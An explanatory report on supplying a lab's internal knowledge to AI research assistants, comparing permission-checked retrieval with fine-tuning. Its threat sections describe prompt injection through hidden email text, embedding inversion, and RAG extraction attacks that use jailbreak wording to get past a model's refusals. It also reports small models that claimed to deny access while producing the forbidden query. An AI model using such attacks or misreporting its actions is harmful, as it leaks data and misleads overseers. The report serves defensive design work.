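# Giving research models a lab's internal knowledge: access-controlled retrieval or fine-tuning

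## Two places to keep a lab's knowledge, and who must not learn it

A company that builds large AI models has a lot of internal knowledge that it does not publish, such as results, failed experiments, code, training methods and plans. A model trained on public text has none of it, so a lab that wants its models to help with research has to supply it. There are two main ways to do this. With *retrieval* (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the documents stay in a store, and software finds the passages relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input. With *fine-tuning*, the lab trains the model further on the documents, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The choice affects how well the model answers and who else, inside and outside the lab, can get at the lab's secrets.

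Labs report that such assistants already do a large share of the work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the automation of its AI research and development on a six-level scale. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (models that run commands and carry out long tasks by themselves) for every day that a human researcher worked, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. These two self-reported figures measure different things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking into Anthropic's research and concluded that AI was speeding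 it up, mostly through people who use models as research assistants and remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). This supports the general picture but does not verify the 26%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives some idea of how valuable a lab's secrets are. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive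 and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An assistant that helps with this research needs the same sort of material that Anthropic redacted.

### What one question requires

A researcher might ask a model a routine question, such as why last month's training run diverged. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A run diverges when the loss rises sharply and does not come back down, which can waste a lot of computing time on a large run.

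Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes similar problems in practice. It mentions sessions in which researchers and Claude tried to work out why a training run kept crashing, and an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. In that incident, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two to three days. Claude didn't need an archive because the fault was still occurring and could be reproduced cheaply. But nobody wants to pay to repeat last month's diverged run just to watch it fail, so the explanation has to come from logs, configuration files, chat threads and write-ups of older experiments.

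Researchers used to put such questions to colleagues. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI reports less traffic on an internal help channel for troubleshooting, and one of its teams has apparently ended its human-staffed support sessions. A colleague could hesitate before describing a confidential project to someone from another team, but the lab has to build a similar safeguard into an assistant.

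The calculations here and later use an invented lab with 400 staff and 60,000 internal documents. A typical researcher is allowed to read 3,000 of them, or 5%. Every document has an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups allowed to read it. The lab draws up these lists by *need-to-know*, the rule that people may read only what their own work requires. If all 400 staff had the typical researcher's level of access, the average document would have 20 permitted readers and 380 staff who must not learn its contents.

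Suppose the answer to the researcher's question lies in two of those documents. In the run's log, an engineer noted that the team had restarted training with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The other document, a write-up from a different project eight months earlier, describes a small experiment that failed at the same learning rate when one part of the model used low-precision arithmetic. Last month's run used the same arithmetic. The older write-up is the secret in this example, because a competitor who read it could avoid the failure without first running into it.

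### Facts, combinations and know-how

Part of the request is for single facts, such as the learning rate after the restart, which one line in one document can settle. Most tests of what a model knows ask for facts like this. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of the two routes by researchers at Microsoft, defines knowledge in the same way. A model answers $N$ multiple-choice questions, each with $L$ possible answers, of which one is correct. Its knowledge score is the number of correct answers divided by $N$, and it has some knowledge of the subject if the score is above $1/L$, the rate expected from blind guessing (25% with four options). The researchers chose subjects that call for little reasoning, but acknowledged that a model that reasons well can still raise its score with educated guesses.

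But neither document explains the divergence on its own. The learning rate in the log and the warning in the older write-up are *facts that must be combined*, and a model that has both can still fail to combine them. Ovadia and colleagues list "reasoning failure", where a model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it properly, among their causes of factual error.

Combining documents also complicates permissions. In the invented lab, the chance that a typical researcher may read both of two documents drawn at random is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. The odds are better for real questions, since people mostly ask about their own projects, but the older write-up belongs to someone else's project, which is where a useful warning is likely to be. The opposite problem is that a researcher who may read both documents can reach a conclusion that nobody has written down, so no ACL covers it.

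A lab also has *know-how*, the skill and judgement that people show in their work and that no single document fully records. An experienced engineer looks at the shape of the loss curve and decides to check the learning rate before the training data, or decides that the run is not worth saving. Anthropic says that people are still better at this kind of judgement, such as telling when an approach is a dead end. It tried to measure part of this judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions, held between January and March 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time,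 and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

Those percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic says it deliberately chose moments where the human's decision had room for improvement. They are also of limited use in choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning. The gain from 51% to 64% may come from better general reasoning, which any lab's model could have, and it doesn't measure how much of one lab's own know-how a model can pick up from that lab's records.

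### Down the retrieval route

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the lab's documents into *chunks*, passages that it will index and retrieve as units. A separate embedding model turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the embeddings in an index, along with the text of the chunks or a pointer to it. If the lab wants to enforce permissions, the index also needs each document's ACL. In most designs, the secret write-up is now stored both in its original folder and in the index.

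When the researcher asks about the diverged run, the same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the search looks for the chunks whose numbers match best. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With toy embeddings of three numbers (real ones are far longer), the question might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), a chunk of the older write-up (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) and a chunk of the travel policy (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The write-up scores 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.94 and the travel policy 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.23, so the write-up ranks higher. The search takes the best $K$ chunks, where the lab sets $K$.

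A *permission filter* then removes every chunk that the researcher may not read. The filter can also run before the ranking, and the order matters. Up to this point the secret has been inside the search service, which needs access to all 60,000 documents because it serves everyone. This makes the service one of the lab's more sensitive programs.

The chunks that survive go into the model's input, along with the question. Ovadia and colleagues write this input as $\tilde{q} = \mathbf{b}_q \,\|\, q$, where $q$ is the original question, $\mathbf{b}_q$ is the retrieved text, and the double bar means that the question follows the text. If the researcher has permission to read the write-up, the input includes its text, and the model can connect the learning rate with the arithmetic. If not, the model has only the log to work with and should say that the cause is unclear.

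Answering with a retrieved secret leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it puts the secret in two new places, the researcher's screen and the *transcript*, which is the stored record of the session's queries, retrieved text, tool calls and replies. If the lab later trains on transcripts, the secret gets into the weights even though nobody decided to put it there.

An agent repeats this loop many times for a single request, because one search leads to another. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Each search has to run with somebody's permissions, and if an agent has its own all-purpose account, the ACL limits on the person who started it no longer protect anything.

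### Down the fine-tuning route

To fine-tune a model, the lab first collects the documents it wants the model to learn, strips their formatting, and splits them into manageable pieces to make a training corpus. The corpus now contains a copy of the secret write-up, usually without its access control list (ACL), because ordinary training works on plain text and doesn't use a list of who may read it.

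Fine-tuning covers several kinds of training. A lab can train a model on pairs of questions and good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. Ovadia and colleagues argue that these methods mainly improve the quality of a model's responses and do not reliably teach it new knowledge. To teach a model the contents of a set of documents, they used continued pretraining, which resumes the original training on the new text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next in the document more likely. The adjustments have to be much smaller than in the original training, since large ones can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of things the model could do before. The lab can train all of the weights, or it can freeze them and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that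 it can attach or remove.

After fine-tuning, whatever the model has learned from the write-up is in its weights, which contain no entry that an administrator could look up and lock. When the researcher asks about the diverged run, the model answers *closed-book*, from the weights alone, with only the question in its input. With retrieval, software could check whether a particular user was allowed to see a particular document, but closed-book answering has no step at which to make that check.

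A model fine-tuned on a lab's write-ups may give an authorised researcher a wrong answer about one of them and still reveal a telling phrase from it to someone who asks two hundred times. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control for company AI systems, cite a long line of research in which models reproduced training text word for word, and did so more as models and training sets grew. They add that a model can also reveal a confidential policy in paraphrase, or when an ordinary user is asking about something else. Ovadia and colleagues observe that models often fail to retain facts that appear only rarely in their training text, and a failed experiment that one person wrote up once is such a fact.

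Ovadia and colleagues compare the two methods to students taking a test. One student has the textbook only during the test, roughly like a model with retrieval. Another studied the book beforehand, like a fine-tuned model. A third lost access to the book when the teacher announced the test and must rely on what they remember. Even within Microsoft, findings differ on which of the first two approaches works better. Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval consistently did better on factual questions with the small models of 2023, while Bhatt and colleagues cite a case study in agriculture for the view that fine-tuning embeds a field's knowledge more effectively. The analogy leaves out people who try to get the knowledge without permission.

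### Four adversaries

The lab must keep its knowledge from four kinds of people. The first is an employee who has a login but no need to know what a given document says. The second is an outsider who has no login but can get the assistant to read their text, for instance by sending an email or filing a bug report. The third is a thief who copies the model's weights, and the fourth is a thief who copies the document store.

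| Adversary | Reach if the lab uses retrieval | Reach if the lab fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without need-to-know | Nothing restricted, provided that the filter and the ACLs are right | Anything the model can repeat or paraphrase from its training documents |
| Outsider who can plant text | Whatever the assistant can retrieve for the user it is serving, if its output travels back | Whatever the weights hold, if the output travels back |
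| Thief of the weights | A general model without the documents | The model and what it learned from the documents |
| Thief of the document store | The full text of every stored document | No retrieval index, but still the original files and the training corpus |

An employee can learn restricted information from a model without meaning to. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not work in human resources and has no access to its files on pay. His company fine-tunes a model on those files, among others, and then lets Bob use it, so he may learn the pay policy on purpose or by accident. In the invented lab, a model trained on all 60,000 documents and open to all 400 staff would give the typical researcher an indirect path to 57,000 documents that he may not open. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it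 was trained on, a strict rule with large drawbacks of its own. Retrieval protects better against this adversary, but only to the extent that its ACLs are correct. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ACLs can be wrong, and cite a November 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had discovered it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

The outsider uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads and then follows. Bhatt and colleagues describe a sender who can only email an employee. The email contains an instruction she cannot see, for example in white text on a white background. When she asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her files as the hidden text directs and includes what it finds in the draft. Every permission check passes because she is entitled to read all of it. Checking whether the recipient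 is also entitled to read it would have stopped the leak, but an ordinary filter doesn't do this. Fine-tuning does not solve the problem, because a model that has learned restricted material can put it into a reply without any search. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore use a general public model whenever someone from outside the organisation takes part in the exchange. An outsider may also get text into the training corpus and so influence how the model behaves later, though he would still need some way to see what it writes.

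The two routes differ most clearly when someone steals the model. A thief who takes a model that depends on retrieval gets a capable model, which may itself be a disaster, but doesn't get the write-up on the failed experiment. This assumes that the lab kept its documents and transcripts out of the model's earlier training. A thief who takes a fine-tuned model has a copy of whatever it learned and can question it for months, without logs or query limits. If the lab trained an adapter, the thief also needs the underlying model, but if that model is freely available, stealing the fairly small adapter file is enough. The stolen knowledge is imperfect, because the model will mix real results with plausible inventions and the thief has no originals to check them against.

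Someone who steals the document store gets the exact wording, the dates and the authors' names, and very likely a working search index. Fine-tuning doesn't remove this risk, because the lab still needs its wiki and code for its staff and for the next round of training. Retrieval adds a central index of documents that were scattered, and fine-tuning puts an inexact copy of their contents on every machine that runs the model.

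## Building a document store that checks permissions on every query

To build a permissioned store, a lab copies its documents along with their ACLs, attaches an ACL to every chunk, passes the user's own identity to the search, filters, and answers with links to the sources. Labs don't have to invent any of this. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the documentation for a commercial search service, covers most of the procedure and several ways it can go wrong. (RBAC, role-based access control, gives access to job roles instead of named people.)

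### Copying the documents and their ACLs

An indexer is a program that reads each document from where it is stored and writes its text and ACL into the search index. Microsoft's indexer collects ACLs automatically from a few storage systems, including SharePoint. For other sources, engineers have to combine the text and permissions themselves. At a research lab, those sources would probably include the chat archive, the experiment tracker and the code.

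A copied ACL can go stale as soon as the indexer finishes. If a manager takes an engineer off a project at noon and the indexer next runs at midnight, the search will keep returning the project's documents to him for twelve hours. Microsoft warns of this kind of lag and gives a similar warning about sensitivity labels (tags such as "confidential"), which the search reads as they stood at the last indexer run.

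The same lag means that someone who has just joined a project can open its documents directly but can't find them through the assistant. She will complain, but the engineer who left has no reason to, so a lab that relies on complaints will miss the leaks and hear only about the harmless errors. Comparing a few hundred copied ACLs with the originals every night would reveal both kinds of error.

Long ACLs are another problem, because the Azure service may not enforce permissions beyond 32 entries per file from one type of storage or 1,000 per file from SharePoint. When engineers load permissions themselves, Microsoft says each permission field holds at most 32 values. The average document in the invented lab has 20 readers, so some documents will have more than 32. Engineers usually list groups instead of people, but groups can contain other groups. Microsoft says developers without built-in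 support have to work out the nested memberships by hand and adjust their code whenever someone's role changes. A lab should test what happens to the 33rd entry before it relies on the filter.

A document store that copies ACLs exactly also copies their mistakes. Documents often inherit the permissions of their folder, and someone may have opened a folder to the whole lab for one presentation and forgotten about it. If the write-up of the failed experiment is in that folder, few people would have found it by chance, but an assistant will find it for anyone who asks about diverged runs. The complaints about Microsoft's Copilot fit this pattern. Over-sharing is hard to spot because it causes no errors and the log shows a permitted read. One check is to search for project codenames from an account with very little access and see what comes back.

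### Chunks and identities

When software splits a document, every chunk needs a copy of the ACL and a pointer to the original. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against discarding, at this stage, the record of where text came from. An empty ACL field should mean that nobody can read the chunk. If it means that everybody can, one crashed indexing job could expose a whole project to the lab, and users would have no sign of the error except more helpful answers.

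*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a study in which defences stayed vulnerable when only 5% to 10% of the permission labels were wrong. In the invented lab, 5% would be 3,000 documents.

The search also has to identify the user. The Azure service requires two credentials, one showing that the application may use the search and another identifying the user. It looks up the user's groups, builds a filter from them and compares it with each document's ACL. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error and no results, which inconveniences users but doesn't expose restricted documents.

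If the assistant uses one service account that can read everything, the search returns the same documents to a director and an intern, and the only protection left is whether the model withholds restricted information. This design is easier to build and often works better in a demonstration than one that checks permissions, because the assistant never lacks a document. Early 2025 previews of Microsoft's service had a similar weakness, because they returned every document if an application sent a valid service key without a user's credential. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and the service now withholds protected documents in such cases. Administrators who need to see everything while debugging must have a special permission and explicitly request full access.

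A lab can test for the service-account problem by having two people with different access ask the same question. If they get the same restricted sources, the assistant is not passing on their identities. The search log will also show the assistant's name on every line. Service accounts are more tempting with agents, because a user's credential may expire during an overnight job, and an engineer may give the agent its own account so the job can finish.

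Some systems follow links between documents after the initial search, so a permitted page can lead to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a design, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorisation again at every link.

### Filtering before or after the search

*Filtering after* the search means ranking the chunks of all 60,000 documents, taking the best 20 and removing any the user isn't allowed to read. *Filtering before* the search means excluding all chunks the user isn't allowed to read and then ranking the rest.

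If a researcher may read 5% of the documents, and a chunk's relevance is independent of whether he may read it, retrieving 20 chunks and filtering afterwards leaves 20 × 0.05 = 1 chunk on average, while filtering first leaves 20. If the 20 chunks all come from different documents, the chance that filtering afterwards leaves nothing is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If they come from five documents, the chance rises to $0.95^5$, or about 77%, because chunks of the same document share an access control list.

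The assumption is too pessimistic for questions about the researcher's own project, where he may be able to read most of the best matches, and too optimistic for questions about other people's projects. In either case, when the search fails, the assistant reports finding nothing even though the user could have opened a relevant document by hand. Alibaba Cloud gives a similar calculation for pgvector, an extension that adds embedding search to the PostgreSQL database. If the search examines 40 candidates and 10% of the rows match the filter, four results remain on average.

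One fix is to fetch more candidates, and the researcher would need 400 to end up with 20 on average. According to PostgreSQL's announcement, pgvector 0.8.0 can keep scanning the index to avoid returning too few results. This helps with the shortage, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that most of the search work still goes to text the user isn't allowed to see.

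Late filtering is also less secure. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the basic test queries. That figure probably counts unauthorised text that entered the system, since a working filter would still keep it from the user. They also cite Budigi and Sirigiri, who moved the check into the database engine and cut leakage between separate customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only two queries, so it is weak evidence on its own.

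The better argument against late filtering is about its design. It leaves forbidden text in the application's memory, where a bug can expose it or a debugging log can record it. The number of results can also leak information. A researcher who usually gets 20 results but gets two when he asks about low-precision arithmetic can guess that the lab has restricted work on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* therefore recommends that a document the user isn't allowed to read have no influence on his search results.

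Filtering first can be slow or inaccurate in very large stores. Their indexes link each embedding to similar ones, and the search follows these links instead of checking every embedding. If the filter rules out 95% of the embeddings, the search may run out of links to permitted ones. Some systems add extra links to prevent this. Others build a separate index for each role, which needs no filter but stores every shared chunk several times. In the invented lab, one index per person would store the average document 20 times. Google Cloud's *Filtered vector search in AlloyDB overview* describes a compromise called inline filtering, which calculates similarity during the search only for rows that pass the filter. It works best when the filter narrows the results moderately.

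The typical researcher in the invented lab doesn't need any of this. If each of his 3,000 documents has ten chunks, an exact search compares his question with 30,000 embeddings. At 1,000 numbers per embedding, that takes 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Alibaba Cloud also recommends exact search when the filter leaves a very small share of the rows. For a research director who is allowed to read almost everything, *Don't Stir the Pot!* finds that late filtering takes less computation. If the lab uses it for her, the permission check should still happen inside the search service, before any text leaves it.

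Some experimental designs also build permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that rotate the embeddings differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. This reduces the need for a filter, but it is much harder for an administrator to see who has access from a rotated list of numbers than from an ACL.

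### Answering with links

The document store has to finish all permission checks before it passes any text to the model. As *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, ordinary permission rules cannot easily constrain what a model writes once it has the documents. If the answer will appear in a shared channel, the lab also has to check the permissions of everyone else who will read it.

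The assistant should link each claim to its source document. The link opens the original in the storage system, which checks the current ACL. This lets users verify the answer and also tests the document store's permission checks. If a user can't open a linked document, the assistant has just shown them text they are no longer allowed to read. Logging these refusals is an easy way to find stale ACLs.

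Sometimes the best source is one the user isn't allowed to see. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, a paper on agents that query company databases, lists three ways to handle a request that is only partly authorised. The agent can refuse, answer from the permitted part and explain that it has done so, or ask the user to narrow the question. An explanation such as "a restricted report on low-precision training matches your question" would reveal much of what the restriction is meant to protect. Ahmed would apply permissions before showing a user any list of possible matches. It is safer for the assistant to add a standard note to every answer, whether or not the filter removed anything, saying that the answer covers only documents the user can read.

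### Summaries, embeddings, caches and memories

An assistant soon produces new text from old documents, such as summaries and saved answers. These *derived copies* need ACLs too. Since a summary may contain anything from any of its sources, only people who may read all of the sources should be able to read it. If $R(d)$ is the set of people who may read document $d$, the readers of a copy $c$ made from $n$ documents are

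$$R(c) = R(d_1) \cap R(d_2) \cap \dots \cap R(d_n).$$

The intersection $\cap$ contains only the people who are in both sets. If 30 people may read the log of the diverged run, 20 may read the older write-up and four may read both, only those four may read the summary.

This rule quickly becomes restrictive. If the invented lab assigned readers at random, two documents with 20 readers each would have one reader in common on average, and three would usually have none. Almost no one could read a weekly digest of every project. The lab can instead write each summary on request, using only what the requester may read, or summarise only documents with the same ACL. Someone with the authority can also review a summary and release it more widely.

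An attacker can turn embeddings back into text. Liu and colleagues describe decoders trained to do this, including Vec2Text. In one study, its reconstructions of unprotected embeddings scored 83 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches the original. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that still allowed searching cut the score to 12. But on clinical notes, the same decoder recovered almost nothing even without a defence, because it struggled with medical language. A lab's jargon might have the same effect, though a thief could train a decoder on similar text. Embeddings marked as deleted can also remain recoverable until someone rebuilds the index.

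Caches save time by storing answers to common questions. Suppose a colleague with full access asks why last month's run diverged, and the answer draws on an older write-up. If someone without access to that write-up asks the same question ten minutes later, the cache returns the same answer without a search, so the permission filter never runs. The cache therefore has to store an access control list (ACL) with each answer and check each new user against it.

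Saved memories are notes an assistant keeps from one session to use in another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends limiting each memory by user, organisation, task and time, and having sensitive ones expire or require explicit confirmation. Session transcripts are also derived copies, and become a bigger risk if the lab later trains a model on them.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has built an internal assistant with many of these parts. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions about company data, such as why a usage figure dipped in December. Research, engineering and finance teams use it, although most of the published examples concern business figures. The data platform behind it serves more than 3,500 internal users and holds 70,000 datasets.

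The agent's two main sources are company documents and database tables. OpenAI copies the documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, embeds them and stores them with their permissions. A retrieval service handles access control when someone asks a question. For database tables, the agent has pass-through access, so it can query only what the user could already query. If the user lacks access to a table, the agent tells them or uses another dataset they may read. Pass-through access avoids relying on outdated copies of permissions, as long as the database checks the user's current rights.

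Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent is "always using your personal token", so it has no all-purpose account to abuse. It works only in private channels or the user's own interface, and it can write only to a temporary area that OpenAI wipes periodically. Her team didn't fine-tune a model for the job. They used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also sold to outside developers, so for this tool, at least, the company kept its internal knowledge outside the weights.

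The agent also has a memory. When a user corrects it or it discovers something useful, it offers to save the lesson. In one case, it didn't know that filtering for a particular experiment required an exact piece of text from the experiment's settings. In a pair of screenshots, the agent had been working on a question for more than 22 minutes without memory, but took 1 minute 22 seconds with it.

Xu and colleagues say that memories can be personal or global, and one screenshot shows two lessons saved to global memory. Neither their post nor Tang's interview reports a leak through this feature, but a global memory could reach people who aren't allowed to read the table or document it came from. The text that identifies an experiment might include the codename of an unreleased product. A correction such as "leave out the customers in the March pilot" would reveal that a pilot took place in March.

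In the invented lab, an engineer who has read the secret write-up might tell the assistant to ignore loss figures from low-precision runs above a certain learning rate, because those runs diverge. If she saves this useful advice globally, all 400 staff can get the write-up's main finding without opening it, and every permission check will pass.

A memory could instead inherit the strictest permissions of everything the assistant retrieved during the session. This would prevent many such leaks, but not one in which the engineer typed a fact she already knew. Asking her to confirm helps only if the question is about who may know the fact, because someone who has just corrected a mistake is more likely to be thinking about whether the correction is right. Xu and colleagues describe only the two scopes, but OpenAI may also use other checks.

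### Asking a language model to decide

ACLs take a lot of work to maintain and are often wrong, so a lab might prefer to describe each role in plain language and let a model decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. In this system, a language model first checks whether a question suits the user's role. Another stage then retrieves documents and writes an answer, which the model also checks against the role. A separate program checks that the documents support the answer.

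They had no real company data, so they used *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy game in which each class of character can cast only certain spells. The store held 603 spell descriptions. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. The best of four models got 85% right, with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines *precision*, here the share of blocked questions that deserved it, with *recall*, the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked:

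$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.87 \times 0.91}{0.87 + 0.91} \approx 0.89.$$

A recall of 0.91 means the system failed to refuse about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions. The precision implies that it refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones, which would frustrate researchers.

A conventional filter that matched the user's role to labels on the documents did better, with 91% accuracy and an F1 of 0.93. Its recall was 0.98, so about five forbidden questions got through. These are weak evidence against the filter, because Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the errors to poor retrieval and to the answering model, which sometimes used its own knowledge of the game. A public model wouldn't know a lab's unpublished results, so it couldn't leak them in this way.

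*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem for databases. Models were given a user's permissions and a question, and had to write a database query or refuse. The paper compared three designs. In the simplest, one model made the decision and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. The third used models fine-tuned on examples of correct decisions.

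Adding a check by a second model generally helped. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, it raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.60 to 0.87 on one collection of databases. Fine-tuning the same model raised the score to 0.93, but the fine-tuned model scored 0.66 on a collection it hadn't trained on. The researchers sorted the permission policies from this harder collection by length and measured how often each design allowed something it should have refused.

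| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes the query | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| A second model checks the query | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The two designs that leaked least on short policies (about 2,700 characters on average) leaked most on long ones (about 22,700), and a lab with 60,000 ACLs would have long policies. Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

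Klisura and colleagues graded the models' decisions with an ordinary program that checked whether the user had access to every table and column the query needed. A lab that has such a program has little reason to use a model for the same check. The rule for documents is even simpler, since the store returns a chunk only if the user is on its ACL, however the request is worded.

The models in both studies were small or are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But if the invented lab's staff and agents make 20,000 searches a day, a model that decides correctly 99% of the time will still make 200 mistakes a day. People can also reword a question until they get the answer they want. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate between the assistant and the store. The gate applies rules written by an accountable authority and never reads the request, so no wording can influence it.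 Ahmed also wants the checks outside the language model, so that nothing the model writes can expand what the user is allowed to see. In his test of 21 questions on invented data, an agent with these checks committed no permission violations, and one without them committed seven. The second agent had no way to refuse, so the test mainly confirms that the checks worked.

A model can help find mistakes in an ACL, which a fixed rule cannot detect. It could read documents in widely shared folders and flag the ones that look sensitive, so that a person can correct the ACL. It could also remove doubtful passages from an answer, as long as it can never add a document that the fixed rule has excluded. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74% when questions didn't name a project, so a lab shouldn't depend on this extra layer.

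### Permitted documents that add up to a secret

Correct ACLs and a perfect filter still leave the *aggregation problem*, in which documents that a user may read together reveal a fact that he may not know. Suppose the invented lab lets only twelve people see how much computation it plans to spend on training its next model. A researcher outside that group may read the computing cluster's calendar, which reserves 20,000 chips for 60 days for a large run. He may also read an engineering note which reports that each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

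$$20{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 60 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

That is the restricted figure, or close to it. The search returned only documents the researcher may read, including both sources, so the strictest-permission rule would let him keep the answer.

He could have done this sum without an assistant, but he would have had to find the two documents and realise that they belonged together. An assistant can do that in one request. The lab can't review the combinations in advance, because a person who is allowed to read 3,000 documents has access to about 4.5 million pairs. Tang describes a harmless use of the same ability, in which a senior leader at OpenAI can combine sales data, engineering metrics and product analytics in a single query. A lab can't simply forbid combining documents, because explaining the diverged run also required it.

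Klisura and colleagues write that permissions for generative systems must also limit what a model can infer, but they tested only whether models follow their permissions, not whether models combine permitted documents to infer a restricted fact. A second model could check each answer for restricted facts, but it would need a list of those facts, which would become one of the most valuable documents in the lab. It would also make mistakes, as the models that decide on access do. It is more practical to start with the few facts that matter most and work out which ordinary documents reveal them. In this example, the lab could change the calendar to show which weeks are taken without showing the number of chips. The researcher could still book time on the cluster but would no longer have the number he needs for the calculation.

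## Measuring how much a user can copy out through queries

An employee with access to 3,000 documents, or someone who has stolen the employee's login, could try to take them to a competitor by having the assistant copy them out, one query at a time. An *extraction attack* is a series of queries meant to make a system reproduce its stored text. Most research on these attacks concerns assistants without a permission filter, where every user can draw on the whole store, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a lab.

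The early attacks were simple. In 2024, Shenglai Zeng and colleagues extracted private records by combining random text, which varied the search, with a request to repeat the retrieved text. The same year, Zhenting Qi and colleagues got 25 customised versions of ChatGPT to leak stored text with at most two queries each.

### Reaching a document and getting it repeated

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. A document $d$ counts as extracted from an answer $r$ if

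$$\operatorname{dist}(d, \phi(r)) \le \tau.$$

Here $\phi(r)$ is the copied text without the rest of the answer, and dist is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.1, so a copy may be wrong in roughly one character in ten. The attacker wants to extract as many different documents as possible with a fixed number of queries.

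An attack query has to make the search return documents that the attacker hasn't seen yet, and then get the model to reproduce them rather than summarise them or refuse. It therefore has one part that steers the search and another that asks for a copy. The second part often includes a *jailbreak*, wording that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

Steering queries toward new documents is difficult because the attacker doesn't know what is in the store. He and colleagues found that aiming each query as far as possible from everything already extracted worked even worse than random text. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and documents occupy only small regions of that space, so a query aimed away from the known documents usually isn't close to any document. The search still returns results, often the same documents as before.

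Their own attack, SECRET, first sends random passages of ordinary text as queries until one retrieves a new document. A small language model then combines that document with details from an unrelated text to write a query that can retrieve similar documents. When these queries stop retrieving new documents, the attack returns to random passages.

One language model proposes requests meant to make the target model copy text, and another scores the replies by how much they look like verbatim copies. The first model then receives the best requests as examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the early requests outright, which gave the first model nothing to learn from, so the researchers started from wording that had already worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That wording took fewer than 16 queries to Gemini to find, on average.

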